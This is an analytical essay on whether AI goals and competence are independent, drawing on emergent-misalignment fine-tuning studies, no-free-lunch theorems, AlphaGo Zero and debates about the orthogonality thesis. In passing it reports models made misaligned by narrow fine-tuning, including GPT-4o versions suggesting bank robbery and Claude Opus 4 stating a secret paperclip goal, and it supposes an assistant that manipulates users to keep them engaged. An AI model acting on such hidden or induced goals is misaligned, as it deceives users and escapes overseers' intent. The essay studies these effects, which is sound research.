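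Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two most recently released models changed least, though Qwen's near-zero result may be due to a training method that reached only part of its unusual architecture. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions researchers usually ask, but it produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, so those questions would have missed part of its effect.

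The effect also depends on details of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to cure misalignment almost immediately, but that this was largely due to a difference in response length. Studies disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a correlation of 0.67 between model size and susceptibility, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship.

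When a persona does spread, it spreads quite predictably. According to *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), how often a model gives unsafe medical advice predicts how often it gives unsafe advice about home repairs, and the relationship is nearly the same across model families and sizes. One would expect this if the models had learned similar associations from similar human text. But restricting training to the later layers weakened the relationship, so developers have some control over how much of the persona spreads.

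Whether training can install nearly any aim or mostly selects familiar ones matters most in new situations. Suppose developers reward a model for moving loaves past the town clock, and all the training examples take place in the daytime. A person doing this would most likely want publicity, so a model that takes on that familiar character might stop at night, when nobody is there to see the bread. A model with the literal aim would carry on. Night-time examples could correct the mistake, and the experiments with decision trees and risk formulas suggest that a model can learn a criterion that fits no particular character. Familiar characters probably matter most where the examples fit more than one aim, and no set of examples can cover every situation.

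Marks and colleagues also allow that a model could have goals that belong to none of its personas. If developers trained an assistant to keep users engaged, it might learn to switch personas whenever a user seemed bored. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas had that goal. They also point out that networks have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning without human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from imitation. They expect longer post-training to create more opportunities for goals outside the personas to develop, especially in settings unlike anything in human text, such as running equipment in hundreds of factories. But they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

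### Whether competence survives the training

If training a model to pursue an odd objective always made it less capable, competence and goals would not be independent in practice. Domingues and colleagues checked for this by testing models on science knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. Averaged over the 13 datasets, six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9. Ministral also shifted the most toward bad behaviour, so some of that shift may have been due to lost ability.

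Coherence fell more than test scores did. The share of answers that made sense dropped in every model, by almost nothing in Qwen3.8-27B but by 26.5 points in Qwen3-8B, even though Qwen3-8B's test scores had improved slightly. A model can evidently keep its knowledge of science and arithmetic while becoming much worse at holding a conversation.

Much of the damage depends on the training method. The car-buying models that Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality, and retraining them on the same rules with DPO recovered much of the loss. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing a low dose for Asian patients. Among the versions that learned a bias, those trained with DPO scored 0.10 to 0.17 higher than those trained by supervised fine-tuning on a measure of how much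 of the original model's medical accuracy they kept, where 1 means no loss.

They reduced the damage further by averaging the weights of the fine-tuned and original models:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original + q × fine-tuned

With q at 1, one of the biased models had a medical accuracy of 0.82 on that scale. Accuracy rose as q fell, reaching 0.97. The bias was as frequent with q at 0.8 as at 1, and became too weak to meet the researchers' standard only when q was 0.6 or below. At least some of the lost competence was therefore a side effect of the training rather than a result of the bias itself.

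These tests measure whether a model keeps its skill at ordinary tasks, not whether it can use that skill to pursue the new objective. Adding chocolate to a recipe or choosing a low dose takes almost no skill. None of these experiments compared a model's success at a hard, odd objective with a model's success at an equally hard but familiar one.

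## Whether these models support a claim about arbitrary goals

The argument from pretrained models to arbitrary goals is that one model can draft a prosecutor's speech, a lullaby and a plan for a wind farm, so its competence isn't tied to a single objective. On this argument, that competence must be a separate part of the system, which developers could direct at any other objective with equal success.

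This argument treats the objectives that people have tried as a fair sample of the rest. If a model succeeded at 1,000 objectives drawn at random from all possible ones, we could be 95% confident that it would succeed at about 99.7% or more of the others. But people chose these objectives, so success with them gives no such assurance about any others. The argument also assumes that a competence that serves many objectives must not depend on the objective at all. It could instead serve many and fail at others, just as a hotel's master key opens hundreds of doors but only those with locks made to fit it.

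### Searching without knowing the objective

The no-free-lunch theorems show how much the choice of objectives matters. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) looks back on these results, the first of which he proved in the 1990s. The theorem for search applies to any searcher that tries options one at a time, never repeats one, and learns how good an option is only by trying it. Averaged over all possible objectives, all such searchers do equally well.

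Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, and an objective labels each "yes" or "no". That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible objectives. A searcher that tries A and then B misses only if both are "no", which happens under two objectives, the one with no "yes" anywhere and the one with a "yes" only at C. So it finds a "yes" within two tries for 6 of the 8 objectives, or 3/4. A searcher that tries C and then B also misses under two objectives, though not the same two. Letting the first result decide the next try doesn't help, because after a "no", each remaining option is a "yes" in half of the objectives still possible.

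The searchers stop being equal once some objectives are more common than others. Wolpert shows that performance then depends on how well the searcher matches the distribution of objectives. For the chance of success, this comes to

chance of success = Σ P(f) S(f)

where P(f) is the probability of objective f, and S(f) is 1 if the searcher succeeds on it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose exactly one option is ever a "yes", and that it is A 80% of the time, B 15% and C 5%. Trying A and then B succeeds 95% of the time, while trying C and then B succeeds only 20% of the time. The better searcher has no general skill that the other lacks. Its order just happens to fit the objectives that come up.

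A search method that gains performance on some objectives loses it on others. According to *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017), some objectives will mislead any method that exploits a pattern, and only random search is immune. So if "any objective" means every possible objective, weighted equally, a model's success on human-typical objectives can't be evidence that it would succeed on all of them. Wolpert warns, however, that the no-free-lunch theorems don't imply that all objectives are equally likely.

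The theorem also assumes that the searcher doesn't know the objective. Someone who knows that only C is a "yes" will go straight to C. The ARC-AGI-3 games, which hide the goal, come closer to the theorem's conditions than a loaf-mover that knows its goal. But knowing the definition of a goal doesn't always help. For example, nobody knows how to choose a plan using the definition of the goal Arbital describes, which is to make a hash of the universe's state come out as zero.

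### Objectives too long to describe

An agent that knows its goal needs some description of it, and almost no objectives have a short one. Take a world with 100 possible outcomes. Write 1 for each outcome that satisfies the objective and 0 for each that doesn't, and the objective becomes a string of 100 digits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such strings. There are fewer than 2⁵¹ descriptions of up to 50 bits (1 + 2 + 4 and so on, up to 2⁵⁰), and each can pick out at most one objective. The proportion of objectives that they reach is therefore less than

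2⁵¹ / 2¹⁰⁰ = 1 / 2⁴⁹

or about one in 560 trillion.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the general form. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For a random string of n bits,

P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2¹⁻ᵏ

In the example, n is 100 and k is 50. The proportion remains tiny even when descriptions are nearly as long as the objective itself. With 1,000 outcomes and descriptions of up to 900 bits, it is at most one in 2⁹⁹.

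The counting argument rules out a claim about arbitrary goals that defenders of the thesis don't need to make. No agent could be given most of these objectives. An objective with no short description is just a list of verdicts, one for each outcome. The list for 100 outcomes fits on a line, but the real world has far more outcomes than any memory could hold verdicts for. An agent couldn't fill in the missing entries either, because 99 random verdicts don't help predict the hundredth. Bostrom's paper already allows that a simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and the strong form of the thesis on Arbital covers only tractable goals.

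Most objectives with short descriptions are still strange. There are about two quadrillion descriptions of up to 50 bits, although many would repeat one another or define nothing. If people had discussed a billion different objectives, and each had such a description, those would make up fewer than one in two million of the total. An example of the rest is a game in which the player must move left as many times as there are blue cells on the screen, which is easy to state but interests nobody. A fair test of pretrained models would sample from objectives like that.

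Goldblum and colleagues offer a reason to expect some success with arbitrary goals. They found that GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that came from simpler formulas. Language models with random weights also gave higher probability to simple continuations. Networks designed for images generalized well to tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, once the researchers had rearranged the tables into pictures. A bias toward simplicity that exists before training can't come from human data, and it should help with objectives that are simple but unfamiliar. However, these experiments tested how networks predict data, not how they pursue goals.

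A preference for simplicity is an assumption about which problems will come up, and Wolpert insists that the mathematics can't justify it. The alternative is hard to accept, because *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that if every pattern were equally likely, a sky that had been blue for 1,000 years would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Because the assumption is about the world, it can help even an agent with a strange goal. An oven heats up the same way whatever the baker wants, so knowledge of ovens should remain useful even if knowledge of what makes a good bakery does not.

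### What it costs to keep a goal replaceable

That reasoning assumes that a model keeps its knowledge separate from its goals, and *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that efficient agents usually don't. A planner that works out every decision afresh can accept any goal, but if it has ten possible actions at each step and looks six steps ahead, it must compare a million plans. An agent with trained habits skips that computation because the answers for one goal are already built into its skills.

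Agents leave out unneeded knowledge in the same way. If developers train an agent from start to finish on a single reward, it learns only what affects that reward. An agent trained on a bakery's profits would not learn which streets pass the town clock, and changing its goal later can't recover that information. The essay therefore treats full orthogonality as one end of a trade-off, with more specialised systems that need fewer resources at the other. It places people and powerful deep learning systems in between.

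Pretraining moves a model some way toward the flexible end. To predict everything that people write, a model needs a lot of knowledge that no single reward would require, perhaps including which streets pass the clock. That flexibility should cover roughly what the text covers, though later training could change it. One reader of the essay predicts that developers will find a chat system easy to direct toward banter and hard to direct toward seeking power, and that the reverse will be true of a system trained to win long games. If that reader is right, the skew will change as developers train more agents on long tasks, and it won't necessarily become more human-typical.

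Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* states a related objection in terms of code. On Taylor's reading, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis implies that

length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + constant

where each length is roughly that of the code needed to specify the thing. But a goal can reuse machinery that the intelligence already contains, and then the whole is shorter than the sum. Goals that reuse more are cheaper to add, so some combinations of intelligence and goal are more natural than others.

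This favours human-typical goals in a model full of human concepts, though perhaps not by much. The goal "move loaves past the clock" reuses the model's concepts of loaves, clocks and movement, and it is far shorter than any description of a good life. Only goals that depend on distinctions the model doesn't make are at a real disadvantage. A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* thinks such cases refute the thesis outright, because a world-model can be too simple to represent some goals.

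That conclusion is too strong. Reuse makes some agents easier to build than the combined difficulty of their parts would suggest, but it doesn't make any agent harder. A strange goal might therefore add no difficulty beyond its own, as Arbital claims, and still add more than a familiar goal of similar complexity that benefits from reuse.

### Values learned along with knowledge

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. The argument starts from the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every consequence that might matter before acting. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game can unfold in some 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Any real intelligence has to ignore nearly all the possibilities, and in living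 things, values determine which ones to ignore. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry without working out whether it is poisonous.

On this account, language models get their filter from human text. They continue a text in ways that people would find plausible, which usually means correct and morally acceptable. If a user asked for a system to maximize paperclip production, the model would consider machinery and materials, but Heylighen sees no chance that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material. Forcing the model to judge everything by the number of paperclips would remove the filter and bring back the explosion of possibilities. Even the list of potential obstacles to production, from termites to sunspots, would be endless.

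Much of a model's sense of relevance probably does come from people in this way, but recognising what is relevant to a plan doesn't require approving of the plan. After training on bad advice about cars, versions of GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, which still reflects accurate knowledge of where money is kept. Most of the models that Domingues and colleagues trained toward bad behaviour also scored nearly as well on tests as before. If knowledge and values were inseparable, changing the models' values should have damaged their knowledge more.

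Heylighen also considers it highly unlikely that the training texts would include criminal plans, but this overlooks crime fiction. Heylighen mentions in passing an exception to the paperclip example, which is that a model may have read discussions of the thought experiment itself. Claude Opus 4 presumably had read such discussions when it gave making paperclips as its secret goal.

### Whether a strange goal would survive competition

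*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible. But it argues that such a goal wouldn't last among agents that improve themselves and compete. The maximizer would have to keep translating the idea of a bent piece of wire into ever more advanced physics, keep treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering that training produced the goal by accident, and resist changes that would make its motives more adaptive. The post expects it to lose to rivals that value intelligence and open options for their own sake.

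Commenters replied that the thesis concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, not which goals win. They added that nobody doubts that competition favours some goals over others. One reader questioned whether competition even favours intelligence, since ants are very successful and swarms of simple agents that copy themselves quickly might beat a few clever ones.

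According to the post, the strongest objection on this point is that an agent with a stupid goal might win once, early on, and then prevent anyone else from competing. The post's answer is that guarding such a lead forever would itself be a hard intellectual problem, so the pressure toward intelligence would continue. That may be true, but an agent can become more intelligent to protect a stupid goal, so the answer doesn't show that the goal would change.

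According to the post, evidence against its view would include increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world. The models that researchers fine-tuned to pursue odd objectives are a poor test of this, because their understanding of the world hardly developed after the fine-tuning. The post also predicts a skew toward goals that build intelligence, whether or not people share those goals. For now, developers and customers select which language models to keep, and they mostly keep the ones that do what people want.

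### Why the defenders do not need these models

Most of these objections concern agents produced by a particular process, such as pretraining or competition. Arbital's claim is about all possible designs, so it allows for some that fit certain goals badly. For example, AIXI-tl is a theoretical agent that can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to rework to care about making huge diamonds in the outside world.

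A related defence appears in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A competent person who had to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family could work out how to make a great many of them, and wouldn't give up just because cubes are boring. The calculations that find the best way to make cubes don't depend on the reason for wanting them. So another mind could have the same calculations connected directly to its actions and make cubes for their own sake. Such a mind might get full marks in an ethics exam without acting on any of the answers.

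The supplement adds that this has no bearing on how easy the cube-maker would be to create. Any method of growing AIs makes some preferences easier to instil than others, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, favours complex, weird and unintended ones. So they also expect trained models to be skewed, but not toward what people want.

Under the possibility reading, neither a language model's successes nor its failures matter much. Problems arise when people defend this modest claim and then rely on a stronger one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to moving from the theoretical possibility of intelligent but hostile AI to the expectation that intelligence and motivation will be almost unrelated. Pretrained models are relevant to the stronger claim, and the human origin of their data matters a great deal for that claim.

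The titanium argument has a consequence for language models because it ties the goals a mind could have to the plans it can make. If a model plans well for an objective when a user asks it to, a version of the same model could pursue that objective without being asked. But if the model plans badly for an objective, acting on the plan won't improve it. A pretrained model could therefore competently pursue only the goals it can plan well for, and a large familiarity gap would mark the limit of those goals.

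### Ordinary means to an alien end

Those ends may include many alien ones even if all of a model's skills are human-typical. Arbital points out that a paperclip maximizer doesn't need to be curious to do science. It only needs to see that research now will lead to more paperclips later. Likewise, people paid by aliens to make paperclips would still remember to grow food and eat it. The loaf-mover needs money, energy and the cooperation of the town council, and it could persuade a bank with much the same business plan that any other baker would use.

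A few unfamiliar steps can still ruin a plan. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent gets each familiar step right 99.9% of the time. If every step is familiar, the project succeeds 37% of the time. If ten of the steps are unfamiliar and the agent gets each of those right only 90% of the time, the chance falls to

0.999⁹⁹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.13

If the agent can notice a failure on an unfamiliar step and try once more, its success rate on those steps rises to 99%, and the project's chance of success recovers to about 34%. Feedback can therefore make up for most of a lack of practice, as it did for the agents that wrote Brainfuck. It can't when a mistake is irreversible or the agent doesn't notice it.

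Familiar means can also mislead an agent. The goal is measured by how many loaves pass the clock, and presumably the same loaf can count twice, so the best plan may be to drive a van of stale bread around the square all night. This plan is technically easy, but advice about running a bakery doesn't lead to it. A model that relied on what people know about bakeries would buy more ovens and open a shop on the square. An agent that scored each plan by an explicit count could find the van plan, whereas one that chose whatever step seemed most plausible, as Heylighen describes, would probably keep trying to bake more bread.

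Ordinary means therefore help most in the early stages, when the loaf-moving agent needs a loan and a driver. They may help less as the agent approaches the best possible result, because plans for different goals have less in common at that point. An agent with only human-typical skills could make good progress toward an alien goal and still achieve much less than a specialist in that goal would.

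### Skill without human examples

A system doesn't have to learn from people. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which knew only the rules of Go, began with random moves, and learned entirely by playing against itself.

For each position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network gives every move a probability, p, and estimates the likely result, v, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then explores 1,600 continuations, guided by the network, and produces a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the program learns the true result, z. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

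(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, and the last penalizes large weights. The middle term is cross-entropy, which pretraining also minimizes, but here the network learns to predict the choices of its own search instead of people's choices.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger version trained for 40 days won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had used human data and beaten top professionals 60–0.

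AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to play new variations more often. It learned ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early, only late in its training. So it did not learn skills in the order people do, and at the highest level, playing well no longer meant imitating people.

This also weakens the claim that any agent with a single utility function must be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities. AlphaGo Zero evaluated positions only by whether it would win, and it learned on its own which moves to consider. Heylighen could fairly answer that Go is a closed world with fixed rules, unlike the weather or a market.

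The method depends on unusual conditions. People supplied the goal, the rules and an exact way of scoring, and the program could play 4.9 million games in three days. Every game had a winner, so even random play gave the program something to learn from. Tirinzoni and colleagues' humanoid lacked this advantage, and without human recordings it learned little besides falling.

AlphaGo Zero doesn't have a replaceable goal either. Its estimate v assumes both players are trying to win. If the aim were to lose, the estimate would be unreliable, and the system would probably need retraining. Developers could use the same training procedure for many different goals, but each trained network would have its own goal.

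David Silver, who led the research, has since left DeepMind to develop the approach further at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) describes him as one of the most dogmatic advocates of learning from experience, which he considered the only way to create AI that could surpass human knowledge. Sovereign AI (2026), a British state fund, invested in the company in April. By September, investors valued it at $5 billion, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, and it was aiming for superintelligence with the methods DeepMind had used for games.

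The valuation reflects investors' hopes and isn't evidence that the methods work where nobody can supply a simulator and an exact score. If they do work there, a skew toward human-typical goals is a feature of pretraining that capable AI can avoid, though developers would still choose most of the goals.

### Height and breadth

AlphaGo Zero was far better than any person at one task, playing Go. "Height" can refer to how far a system exceeds people at an objective, and "breadth" to how many different objectives it can serve. The two are easy to confuse because people who see an astonishing result at one task naturally assume that the system could do anything.

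Mathematics provides the greatest recent example of how high a model's competence can reach. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported that month, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. People had failed to prove the hypothesis since it was proposed in 1859, so a model's competence clearly isn't limited to what the writers of its training data could do.

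Yet few goals are more human-typical than this one. Mathematicians had written about the hypothesis for generations, worked out its consequences, and recorded many failed attempts. People had set this goal themselves and badly wanted to reach it. A model that was superhuman only at the things people care about, and mediocre at the rest, would still have found this proof.

The result does suggest some breadth in the intermediate goals Claude can help reach. A proof that difficult almost certainly includes intermediate statements that nobody had posed as problems before, so Alpöge and Claude had to recognize which ones were worth proving. But they could use the final theorem as a guide, and generations of mathematicians had learned what sorts of statements might help prove it.

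Mathematics would also be a good place to measure breadth directly. A program can generate any number of precise statements that nobody has a reason to care about, such as claims about a sequence of digits that follows an arbitrary rule. A proof checker can check proofs of these the same way it checks proofs of famous conjectures, and nothing in them would make a model refuse. Researchers could pair pointless theorems with interesting ones whose shortest known proofs are of similar length, remove any that appear in the training data, and compare how often a model proves each kind. Interesting theorems may have more structure for a proof to exploit, so the pairs would have to match in more than proof length. If a gap remained after such matching, it would be hard to attribute to missing tools or reluctance.
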